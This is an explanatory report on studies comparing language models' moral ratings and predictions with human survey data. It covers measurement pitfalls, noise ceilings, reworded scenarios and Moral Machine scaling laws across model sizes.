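# Do larger language models predict human moral judgments more accurately, and for whom?

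## What is being predicted, and how agreement is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words come next. It learns to do this from a vast body of human writing that is full of praise, blame and advice, so a trained model contains a good deal of information about what people approve of. Psychologists and computer scientists have spent several years measuring how much, by asking models moral questions and comparing their answers with the ones people gave to the same questions in surveys. The results matter to AI safety researchers because of value learning, in which an AI system infers people's values from data in order to act on them. If larger models predict human moral judgments more accurately, part of value learning may get easier as models improve.

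The evidence on whether agreement rises with model size is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come closer to human choices about whom a driverless car should spare. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with a representative sample of Americans on 116 short moral vignettes and finds that each developer's larger and more capable models are further from the human baseline.

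Agreement also depends on whose judgments the models are compared with. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026), which covers 25 countries, 5% of adults in Sweden call homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 96% in Nigeria. A model that gives a single answer cannot match the majority view in both countries. Opinion can also differ widely within a country. In Greece, 40% of men and 20% of women hold that view, as do 59% of Protestants and 34% of Catholics in the United States. Agreement with an overall human average could therefore rise even if predictions improved only for people whom models already predicted well.

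### Size, release date and capability

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The models in this literature range from 117 million parameters, for the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, to about a trillion. Models are first trained to predict text in a large collection of documents, much of it in English. Most then go through instruction tuning, further training that teaches them to follow requests as an assistant would. Reasoning models are trained further to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

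Larger models are often also newer and more capable, so it is hard to tell which of these properties explains a difference in accuracy. A developer that builds a larger model usually also changes the training text and the tuning. Companies that sell closed models such as GPT-5 generally do not publish parameter counts, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 can be compared by release date but not by size. Even a published count can be ambiguous, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word.

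Comparisons across developers have the same problem. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared many models with international survey data. Google's Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, reached a correlation of 0.44, while Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, reached 0.04. The two models also differ in maker, training text and tuning, so this gap doesn't show that size hurts. Few studies isolate the effect of size by comparing models from one family that have the same training but different parameter counts.

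### Three tasks that studies mix

To get a model's own judgment, researchers ask it what is right or acceptable without mentioning anyone else, then compare its answer with a human average. A mismatch shows disagreement but not necessarily an error about people's views, since a model can rate an act more harshly than most Americans do and still accurately predict their ratings.

Predicted judgment is the model's estimate of how a named group would answer, and this estimate can be factually wrong. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and checked the estimates against survey data from 90,802 people.

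In persona prompting, researchers ask the model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as a 60-year-old Catholic woman in rural Poland. They can compare its answer with that of a real respondent who has those traits, or combine many such answers to simulate a population.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues ran all three in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026). Four models gave their own ratings of 144 scenarios. GPT-4.1 and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters estimated the average answers of national samples in 32 countries to questions about family life. The Llama model also answered as 16,000 respondents, given each one's sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of neighbourhood.

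Results from one task do not carry over to another. Developers deliberately shape the opinions an assistant expresses, so a model's own judgments could move away from the public's while its estimates of public opinion improve. Some prompts also leave it unclear which task the model is doing. Mohammadi and colleagues used two sentence templates, one of the form "In {country}, {topic} is {judgment}" and one that begins "People in {country} believe". The second plainly concerns opinion, but a model could complete the first with a verdict on the act itself.

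### The human yardsticks

In the simplest benchmark, participants read short descriptions of acts and rate each one, and researchers average the ratings for each act. Dillion and colleagues had 727 people, matched to the US population on ethnicity, gender and age, rate acts from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral).

Comparisons between countries usually use the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey repeated in waves. Respondents rate 19 actions, including stealing property, divorce, accepting a bribe and the death penalty, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Wave 7 ran from 2017 to 2022 in more than 60 countries and territories, mostly through face-to-face interviews. The target was 1,200 effective respondents for most countries and 1,500 or more for very large or diverse ones.

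Pew's 2013 morality questions are the other common choice. Interviewers in 40 countries asked about eight matters, from contraception to gambling, and offered three answers: morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, or not a moral issue (Pew Research Center, *Morality Interactive Topline Results*, 2014). To compare the answers with a model's output, Mohammadi and colleagues count "acceptable" as +1, "unacceptable" as −1 and everything else as 0, then take the average. France and Brazil both score 0.38 on divorce under this rule, so a model could match both scores exactly without capturing how differently the two countries answered. In France, 5% called divorce unacceptable and 52% said it was not a moral issue, while in Brazil the figures were 24% and 10%.

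Opinion has also changed since the 2013 survey. When Pew repeated many of the questions in 2025, the share of Kenyans who call divorce wrong had fallen from 59% to 30%, while in India it had risen from 53% to 65%. Studies from 2025 still use the 2013 figures, so a model would score lower for having current information about Kenya.

The MFQ-2, a questionnaire that Atari, Haidt and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, asks about general concerns instead of particular acts. Respondents rate how well 36 statements, such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue", describe them on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings are averaged in groups of six to give scores for care, equality, proportionality (reward according to contribution), loyalty, authority and purity. The team developed the questionnaire with data from 25 populations, partly because other researchers had found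 that people in different countries responded to the older version in different patterns, so their scores might not be comparable. The samples are smaller than those of the WVS. The largest of the three studies had 3,902 people in 19 populations, or about 205 per population.

The "WEIRD" in that title stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan coined the label in *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010) for the people behavioural scientists mostly study. They cited a count of papers in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of subjects came from Western industrialized countries with 12% of the world's population. They estimated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

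Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparative studies of perception, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and other topics. They concluded that results varied substantially between populations and that WEIRD subjects were often at the extreme, so a narrow sample can mislead about people in general. They expected humans to share much of their psychology, but argued that such narrow samples couldn't show which parts were shared.

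The worry applies to language models because so much of their training text comes from the same societies. But the societies under that label differ from one another. Henrich and colleagues treated Americans as unusual even among Westerners, and in the 2025 Pew figures, 90% of Americans say that a married person's affair is morally wrong, compared with 53% of people in France.

### Correlation, error and the noise ceiling

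Most studies report a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Adding a constant to all the scores in one set, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change r. If people rate three acts −2, 0 and 2 and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is 1, even though the model is two points off on two of the three.

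Measures of prediction error detect this. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gaps, here (2 + 0 + 2) / 3, or about 1.33 points. Mean squared error gives large misses extra weight by averaging the squares of the gaps, (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or about 2.67. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared gaps, √8 or about 2.83. This is the straight-line distance between the two sets of ratings when each is treated as a point in space. Because it tends to grow with the number of questions, distances from studies with different questionnaires are not directly comparable.

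The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. In the scenario ratings of Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the human averages, 0.97. But Qwen-3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, had the lowest squared error, 0.57, compared with 1.00 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratings were not significantly too high or too low overall, so its extra error more likely arose because its ratings were more spread out than the human averages.

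The human averages come from finite samples, and a different sample would have given slightly different numbers. This limits how closely any predictor can match them, and the best possible agreement is called the noise ceiling. Dillion and colleagues estimated the noise by randomly splitting their participants in half 1,000 times and comparing the two halves, which differed by 0.23 points per scenario on average. An average over everyone is less noisy than an average over half, and simple sampling theory puts its typical error at about half that gap, or 0.12 points. Squared, that is a few hundredths of a point, far below the best model's squared error of 0.57. The models therefore still have plenty of room to improve, although a correlation of 0.97 makes them look close to the ceiling.

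When the answers are labels such as "wrong" and "not wrong", disagreement between people has a similar effect. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), agreement among the human annotators was 0.881, and the strongest open model agreed with the human majority at 0.859. The human figure is a useful reference point, but a model could in principle exceed it, because a majority verdict is steadier than any one annotator's.

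### Three levels of accuracy

A model can be accurate about moral opinion in several ways, and a single correlation may combine them. Between-issue accuracy is how well the model ranks issues, such as theft and divorce, by how acceptable people find them. Between-country accuracy is how well it ranks countries by how acceptable their people find a single issue. Individual-level accuracy is how well it predicts one person's answer.

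An invented example shows how the first can be mistaken for the second. Suppose two countries rate three acts on the ten-point WVS scale. Country A gives theft 1.5, divorce 7 and gambling 5. Country B gives them 2, 3 and 4. A model gives both countries the same ratings of 1.75, 5 and 4.5. The usual procedure pools all six pairs of human and model ratings into one correlation. The human and model ratings both average 3.75, so the next step is to subtract 3.75 from every rating and multiply each human result by the matching model result.

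| Country and issue | Survey | Model | Survey − 3.75 | Model − 3.75 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, theft | 1.5 | 1.75 | −2.25 | −2.00 | 4.5000 |
| A, divorce | 7.0 | 5.00 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 4.0625 |
| A, gambling | 5.0 | 4.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
| B, theft | 2.0 | 1.75 | −1.75 | −2.00 | 3.5000 |
| B, divorce | 3.0 | 5.00 | −0.75 | 1.25 | −0.9375 |
| B, gambling | 4.0 | 4.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

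The products add up to 12.25. The squares of the survey column's deviations add up to 20.875 and those of the model's to 12.25. The correlation is the sum of products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

r = 12.25 / √(20.875 × 12.25) ≈ 0.77

The correlation of 0.77 gives no information about how well the model predicts cultural differences, because the model gives every country the same score on a given issue. Subtracting each issue's average from its scores leaves differences between countries in the survey. On divorce, for example, country A is 2 points above the average and country B is 2 points below. The same subtraction turns all the model's scores into zeros, so their correlation with the survey is undefined.

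If the model's ratings for divorce are changed to 4.5 in country A and 5.5 in country B, the model ranks the two countries in the wrong order, but the pooled correlation is still 0.63.

In real surveys, people in most countries condemn theft and bribery far more than divorce, and a model needs very little knowledge to reproduce that pattern. A correlation pooled across issues and countries can therefore be high even when the model predicts differences between countries poorly. Mohammadi and colleagues report pooled correlations, while Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson (2024), in *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality*, first normalized the scores within each issue.

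Individual-level accuracy is usually the lowest of the three, because people within a country disagree and each person's answer is partly random. Dillion and colleagues found that the Llama model's predictions of national averages had a correlation of 0.50 with the actual averages, pooled over countries and questions. When the same model answered as particular respondents, its answers had a correlation of 0.28 with those people's actual answers.

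## Average moral ratings in United States samples

The simplest test compares a model's ratings of short scenarios with the average ratings from a sample of people. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports this test for text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The 464 scenarios came from five published papers and included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95. Earlier models had reached 0.79 on a cruder task, sorting acts into immoral and not immoral.

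The team had doubted that a language model could do this, and they described the result as a single anecdote. They suggested that moral ratings might be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few features that are clear from a short text: whether someone acted on purpose, whether damage followed, and whether the victim was vulnerable. The model did worse when intuitions conflict. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

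Before the test, the researchers gave the model 16 other scenarios as examples. These could have taught it how people use the rating scale, so its answers were probably somewhere between its own judgment and a prediction of the human average.

In one of the five sets of scenarios, the correlation was above 0.93 across genders and age groups. This may not show equal accuracy for everyone, because if men and women, or old and young, largely agree about which acts are good or bad, a model that matches one group will also match the other. The team expected models to be most accurate for Western English speakers, and thought models could not represent people whose cultures are missing from the training text, such as the Hadza of Tanzania.

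### High correlations from clear-cut scenarios

A correlation of 0.95 is easier to reach than it looks when most of the scenarios are plainly good or plainly bad. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) collected new ratings from Americans for 30 of the 464 scenarios, on a scale from −4 to 4, and published the average for each one. The 16 good acts all averaged between 2.40 and 3.40, and the 14 bad acts between −3.49 and −1.96. A rater that gave 3 to every good act and −3 to every bad one would have a correlation of 0.99 with these averages. The four models in the study had correlations between 0.97 and 0.99.

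The full set of 464 probably contains more acts of middling severity, so telling good acts from bad might not be enough to reach 0.95 there. But that distinction is the easy part of the task, and it still accounts for much of any such figure.

Matthew Grizzard, a communication researcher, and his team collected ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations from 940 people and compared them with ratings from text-davinci-003 and the later GPT-4o. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings were highly correlated with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. One model gave only 9 different ratings across the 60 situations and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57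 different values, so some situations that people rated quite differently got identical scores from the models.

Dillion and colleagues replied in their 2026 study that newer models may have less of this problem. They tested whether each model's ratings were too high or too low on average, and found no significant bias in GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 or Qwen-3-32B. Only GPT-3.5 was biased, rating the older scenarios too harshly. But this test cannot detect the pattern that Grizzard's team described, in which a model rates good acts too high and bad acts too low, because the two errors cancel in the average.

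On the 30 scenarios from Schröder and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave the good acts an average rating of 3.7, compared with 3.0 from people, and the bad acts −3.9, compared with −2.7. These differences nearly cancel when averaged over all 30 scenarios, leaving the model's ratings only 0.15 points lower than the human ones, even though the typical gap on a single scenario was 0.9 points.

A researcher with some human data could correct this exaggeration by shrinking a model's ratings toward the middle of the scale, so for some purposes it is harmless. But shrinking cannot separate situations that people rate differently and the model scored the same.

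### Newer models have smaller errors

The 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues used 72 of the 2023 scenarios and 72 new ones. Over all 144, correlations ran from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5, a small range for models released years apart. On the 72 older scenarios, the correlations for all four models were between 0.97 and 0.98.

Correlations this high can hardly show an effect of model size, because they have almost no room to rise. They are also too imprecise to separate the models. With 72 scenarios, a measured correlation of 0.975 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.96 to 0.98, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. Squared error on the same scenarios ranged from 0.53 to 1.56, a threefold difference that does not show in the correlations.

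Over the whole set, squared error fell from 1.92 for GPT-3.5 to 1.37 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.00 for GPT-5. The square roots give typical errors of about 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 points on the nine-point scale. OpenAI released the three models in that order, so its newer models came closer to average American ratings. This doesn't establish that size is the reason, because GPT-4o-mini is the small version of GPT-4o and size probably did not rise steadily from each model to the next.

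Qwen-3-32B had the lowest squared error of the four models, with a typical error of about 0.75 points, although it is almost certainly far smaller than GPT-5. This shows that a fairly small model can match American averages more closely than a leading one, which is evidence against a simple effect of size. It does not show that smaller models are better, because Qwen comes from a different developer, Alibaba, and was trained differently.

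Sampling noise accounts for little of the error, even for Qwen. Researchers comparing models from one family could therefore still find that model size affects accuracy on these average ratings, if they measured error as well as correlation.

### Memorized answers and reworded scenarios

Some of the 2023 scenarios came from published collections of test items, which may well have been in the models' training text. A model could then have learned the scenarios, or even the average ratings, without being able to judge a new case. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues checked that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorized the scenarios. But a model might also do well because its training text contained many similar sentences, which is harder to rule out.

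Schröder and colleagues suspected that language models depend on familiar wording in this way. They argued that because a model learns from sequences of words, it can be expected to handle new sequences that resemble old ones, but will not necessarily follow a change in meaning. To test this, they rewrote each of their 30 scenarios to change its meaning with minimal changes to the words. Of the 374 Americans in the final sample, some rated the original scenarios and the others rated the rewritten ones. The instructions told both people and models that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that this was not a mistake.

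The change in meaning moved human ratings by an average of 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's ratings moved by 0.42 points and GPT-3.5's by 0.75. Five of the pairs show what happened:

| Original act, with the change | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
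| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner (key) | 3.36 | −0.47 | 3.64 | 3.74 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself (food for one's children) | 2.56 | −0.32 | 3.70 | 3.81 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame (shave) him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbour (mosquito) | −2.36 | 1.22 | −3.47 | −3.28 |

On the reworded scenarios, the correlation with human averages fell from 0.97 to 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.99 to 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.64, and its ratings moved by 1.18 points. Centaur, a version of the same Llama model further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, reached 0.61, so the extra training evidently didn't help here. Schröder and colleagues concluded that psychologists should not use language models in place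 of participants.

Part of the fall in correlation arises because average human ratings varied less across the reworded scenarios (standard deviation 1.3 points) than across the originals (2.9 points). When these averages are closer together, prediction errors of the same size lower the correlation more. But the models' errors also grew, as the table shows.

Dillion and colleagues objected in 2026 that many of the new versions made little sense. In one, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. People rated the reworded scenarios from Schröder and colleagues as more confusing than the originals, with an average of 2.70 compared with 1.45, and also disagreed more about them. If participants don't know what a scenario means, their average rating is a poor standard for a model.

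Across their four models, errors were 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. To measure how much of this gap confusion could explain, they adjusted for it, which reduced the gap to 0.63 points. Adjusting for human disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

The reply is only partly convincing. With 30 pairs of scenarios, the final estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which is compatible with both no remaining gap and one as large as the original. As Dillion and colleagues acknowledge, people may also disagree because a case is morally difficult, so adjusting for disagreement can remove some real failures. Several of the worst errors also involve morally clear scenarios. For example, GPT-4o-mini rated a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners about as highly as a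 campaign to free innocent ones.

The 72 new scenarios in the 2026 study are better evidence than the older ones. Dillion and colleagues rewrote each older scenario to change how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the person meant to do it. People found the new versions almost as clear as the originals, with an average confusion rating of 1.58 compared with 1.44. The models' correlations with human averages ranged from 0.89 to 0.95, somewhat lower than on the older scenarios, but their average error was 0.08 points larger, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.20.

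Memorizing particular test items therefore cannot explain most of the agreement, since errors should then have grown much more when the items changed. However, the new scenarios still resemble the old ones, and they describe ordinary help and harm, which are common in the training text. The results do not show how models would rate acts unlike anything people have written about.

Newer models may be better at recognizing strange wording. Dillion and colleagues asked three models to predict how confusing people would find each scenario. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.31 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.81 for GPT-5. A model that can predict this confusion is presumably responding to more than a scenario's resemblance to a familiar sentence. However, the study's estimate of the gap on the reworded scenarios pools all four models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5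 still makes mistakes like those in the table.

Models that agree with people on familiar cases could also disagree with them on new ones if they reach the same verdicts for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compared the reasons behind verdicts on 500 short cases. Models more often cited harm, safety, respect and justice, while people more often cited promises, trust, kindness and the particular context. For example, a rater who objects to broken promises only because they hurt someone will agree with most people when a broken promise does harm, but disagree when it hurts nobody.

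### Predicting everyday norms

The studies so far mostly asked models for their own ratings. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) instead asked models to predict the average American rating. It covered everyday social norms, which are milder than most moral questions. The study combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated how appropriate the behaviour was in a random 50 of these scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 9.

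The researchers told each model to imagine that people in the United States had rated a scenario and to estimate the average to two decimal places. They asked five times and averaged the answers. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the human averages, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.94. They then calculated how far each participant's ratings were from the group averages and compared this with the model's error. GPT-4.5 was closer to the averages than every one of the 555 participants. Three models released later in 2025 did nearly as well:

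| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants outperformed | Participants outperformed, whole-number answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because participants could only answer in whole numbers. Rounding the models' estimates to whole numbers barely changed the result.

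But the comparison still favours the models, because they were predicting the average while the participants were giving their own ratings. Someone who knows that most Americans would rate a behaviour 5, but personally thinks it deserves an 8, will answer 8 and appear to be 3 points wrong.

The spread of the ratings gives an estimate of the size of this advantage. The averages had a median standard error of 0.32 with about 40 ratings per scenario, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a typical person's rating would be about 1.6 points from the average. A participant who knew American norms perfectly but answered the question as asked could easily have an error that large, so a model could beat that participant without knowing more about what Americans think.

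Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared norm. In their view, a person who calls singing on a bus inappropriate is estimating what their society accepts, much as the model does, and is saying little about their own taste. They cite psychological research in which people routinely infer others' attitudes when making social judgments.

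This defence is reasonable for bus etiquette, where what is appropriate depends largely on what other people will tolerate. It would be weak for a question such as whether divorce is wrong, on which many people knowingly disagree with the majority. Even for etiquette, nobody told the participants to set their own views aside. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that a direct test would ask both people and models to predict the group average.

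The absolute errors are more informative than the ranking against people. GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 points is small on a ten-point scale, but because of sampling noise, even a perfect predictor would miss the measured averages by about 0.26 points.

The results do not support the idea that each new model is more accurate. GPT-5's estimates explained more of the variation than GPT-4.5's (91% compared with 89%), but their average error was larger. GPT-5 ranked the scenarios slightly better while placing them less precisely on the scale. Neither measure shows whether larger models are more accurate, because the sizes of all four models are undisclosed.

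The models also tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Sampling noise in the human ratings would produce a correlation of only about 0.1 in this study. It produces some correlation because all four models are compared with the same human averages, so if chance made one average too low, every model would seem to overestimate how acceptable that behaviour was.

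All four models overestimated how acceptable Americans find kissing at the movies, with estimates from 6.11 to 7.53 against an actual average of 4.57. Americans rated mumbling at the movies 4.00 on average, but no model's estimate was above 2. Americans rated reading in church 6.43, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also underestimated it.

Strimling and colleagues speculate that books and films make kissing in a cinema look more welcome than it is to people sitting nearby. Mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema, although the word usually suggests a fault. Participants probably took reading in church to mean reading hymns and scripture, whereas the models' low ratings would be appropriate for reading a novel during the service.

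These errors are also evidence against memorization, because a model reproducing published averages would not make such large ones. GPT-4.5's largest error was for waving to a friend in one's own room, which it estimated at 3.02, almost 5 points below people's rating of 7.72.

Averaging the answers of several models cancels only the errors they don't share, so shared errors limit what a user can gain by consulting more than one. If these errors come from the way people write about cinemas and churches, a larger model trained on the same kind of text could reproduce them. GPT-5 did avoid some of GPT-4.5's worst errors, including the one about waving, so at least some can be corrected. All of these ratings come from Americans, and the models' errors about everyday norms in other countries could be larger or of a different kind.

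## Model size and agreement on moral dilemmas

Research on driverless-car dilemmas tests the effect of model size more directly than the studies of American ratings, because it covers dozens of models, from very small to very large, and their agreement scores are still well below the maximum.

### From choices to preference weights

The human choices in this research come from the Moral Machine website. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million visitors in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the visitor chose what it should do.

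The dilemmas varied in nine ways. Six concerned the potential victims: humans or pets, more or fewer, young or old, female or male, fit or unfit, and high or low in social status. The other three were whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether a group was inside the car, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Because the website varied these features at random, the team could estimate the influence of each one separately, even though a single dilemma could combine several.

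Their measure, the average marginal component effect, works as a preference weight. It is the probability that people spare a group with one version of a feature, minus the probability that they spare a group with the other version, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. Suppose 1,000 dilemmas each set a young group against an old one, and visitors spare the young group in 745 and the old group in 255. The weight for youth is then 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49, the value Awad and colleagues found. The weight would be 0 if age made no difference and 1 if visitors always spared the young.

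*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) adapts the test by presenting the dilemmas as text. Each model is prompted for its own judgment about which of two outcomes, "Case 1" or "Case 2", is better for autonomous driving. The study estimates nine weights for each model from thousands of answers, and measures disagreement with humans as the Euclidean distance between these weights and the nine human weights.

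The size of these distances is easier to interpret beside a model that answers at random. According to bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, the human weights are roughly 0.6 for sparing humans over pets, 0.7 for larger groups, 0.5 for the young, 0.4 for people who obey the law, 0.3 for high status, 0.2 for the fit, and 0.1 each for women and pedestrians. The weight for staying on course is close to zero. Random answers would make all nine of the model's weights about zero, so its distance would be:

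√(0.6² + 0.7² + 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.2

Slightly different rounding gives 1.1. A model with a larger distance than this would do better by flipping a coin.

### Distance falls slowly as size grows

For *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Some configurations differ only in whether extended reasoning is switched on. Most answered 10,000 dilemmas, but those with extended reasoning answered 5,000 because they took longer.

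Larger models were closer to the human weights. The Spearman correlation between size and distance, which compares only their rank orders, was −0.73. The best-fitting curve was a power law, in which distance D depends on size S as follows:

D ∝ S^−0.10

Under a power law, a given proportional increase in model size always reduces the distance by the same proportion. A model ten times as large has 10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79 times the distance, a cut of about 21%. Doubling the size cuts the distance by about 7%. Halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large, since (2^10)^−0.10 = 1/2. The standard error of the exponent is 0.01, and changing the exponent by that much in either direction changes the factor of a thousand to roughly 550 or 2,200.

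The coefficients that Takemoto reports for a regression on size alone also give the typical distance at each size:

| Parameters | Typical distance from human weights |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 |
| 10 billion | 1.11 |
| 100 billion | 0.89 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 |

The smallest models are therefore further from the human weights than random answers would be, and the curve reaches the level of random answers somewhere between 5 and 11 billion parameters. Much of the improvement with size only brings models up to that level. A typical model with 1,000 billion parameters is only about 40% of the way from random answers to the human weights. If the curve continued, halving the remaining distance would take about a million billion parameters.

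### Family, release date and reasoning

Larger models could be closer to people because of who made them or when, rather than because of their size. Takemoto tested this with a regression that gave each model family its own starting level and slope. The relationship with size remained, and the fitted line for every family slopes downward. The families were DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and a fifth group for all other models. The control is weaker for the fifth group because it combines models from different developers, including GPT, Claude and Mistral. Each group also has only 8 to 19 models.

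Adding the release date did not improve the fit (p = 0.76). This is some evidence that newer training methods do not explain the trend, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which is too short a period to rule out gradual change. The regression also cannot separate the number of parameters from the amount of training computation, since developers usually increase both together. Takemoto acknowledges that only controlled experiments could isolate size, and that these would be impractical at the scale of current models.

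Extended reasoning did reduce the distance, but less so in larger models. In the regression that includes it, reasoning lowers the logarithm of distance by 0.156 at 1 billion parameters, and this benefit shrinks by 0.057 for each tenfold increase in size. Reasoning therefore cuts the distance by about 30% at 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion, and the benefit disappears at around 500 billion.

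The same coefficients imply that size matters less for reasoning models. A tenfold increase in parameters cuts their distance by about 14%, compared with 24% for other models, and halving their distance would take about 60,000 times as many parameters. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the overall exponent overstates how much reasoning models would gain from greater size.

### Models of the same size can differ greatly

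Size accounts for half of the variation in distance (R² = 0.50, on a logarithmic scale). A typical model's distance is about 24% above or 20% below the curve fitted to size alone, so models of equal size often differ by as much as a tenfold increase in size would predict. Takemoto observed less scatter among large models, based on the graph rather than a statistical test. If the pattern holds, large models are more predictable as well as closer to human judgments on average.

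Some of the model sizes are also uncertain. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models, Takemoto used estimates from a paper about detecting errors in clinical notes. The trend does not depend entirely on these estimates, because bin Ahmad and Takemoto had already found it in an earlier set of 52 models, among the open models with published sizes, although the correlation was weaker (−0.54).

That earlier study also followed successive versions of the same model. Developers often changed the training without much change in size, and the distance from people could move either way:

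| Model line | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion (1, 1.1, 2) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama, 7–8 billion (2, 3, 3.1) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama, 70 billion (3, 3.1, 3.3) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet, size undisclosed (3, 3.5, updated 3.5) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The distance of the 8-billion-parameter model doubled from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. On Takemoto's curve, shrinking a model about a thousandfold would have the same effect. The distance of the 70-billion-parameter model hardly changed, which fits the observation that larger models vary less. OpenAI's newer models did not improve steadily either. Versions of GPT-4 had distances of 0.6 to 0.8, while most versions of the later GPT-4o had distances of 0.9 to 1.0.

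### An average of people who disagree

A model can agree with most people and still be far from the human weights. The human weight for youth is 0.49 because about a quarter of choices spared the old. A model that always spares the young has a weight of 1, which is 0.51 from the human value. It therefore counts as slightly further from people than a model that ignores age, whose weight of 0 is only 0.49 away.

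bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that GPT-4's weights for humans over pets and for larger groups were above 0.9, and that many models favoured women or pedestrians much more strongly than people did. Making a model less decisive can therefore reduce its distance from human preferences. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) reports that randomly disabling parts of models while they answered made them less certain and significantly improved their agreement with human choices in Moral Machine dilemmas, although the models were no larger. A power law for distance thus partly reflects how firmly models answer, as well as what they favour.

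The crowd was not a representative sample. Visitors chose to use the website, and most of those who completed its survey were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Only 27% were women. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American visitors to match census data on gender, age, income and education, and every preference kept its direction except the very weak one between passengers and pedestrians. The excess of young men therefore doesn't explain the main American preferences, but people who seek out a website about driverless cars may differ from others in ways the census doesn't record.

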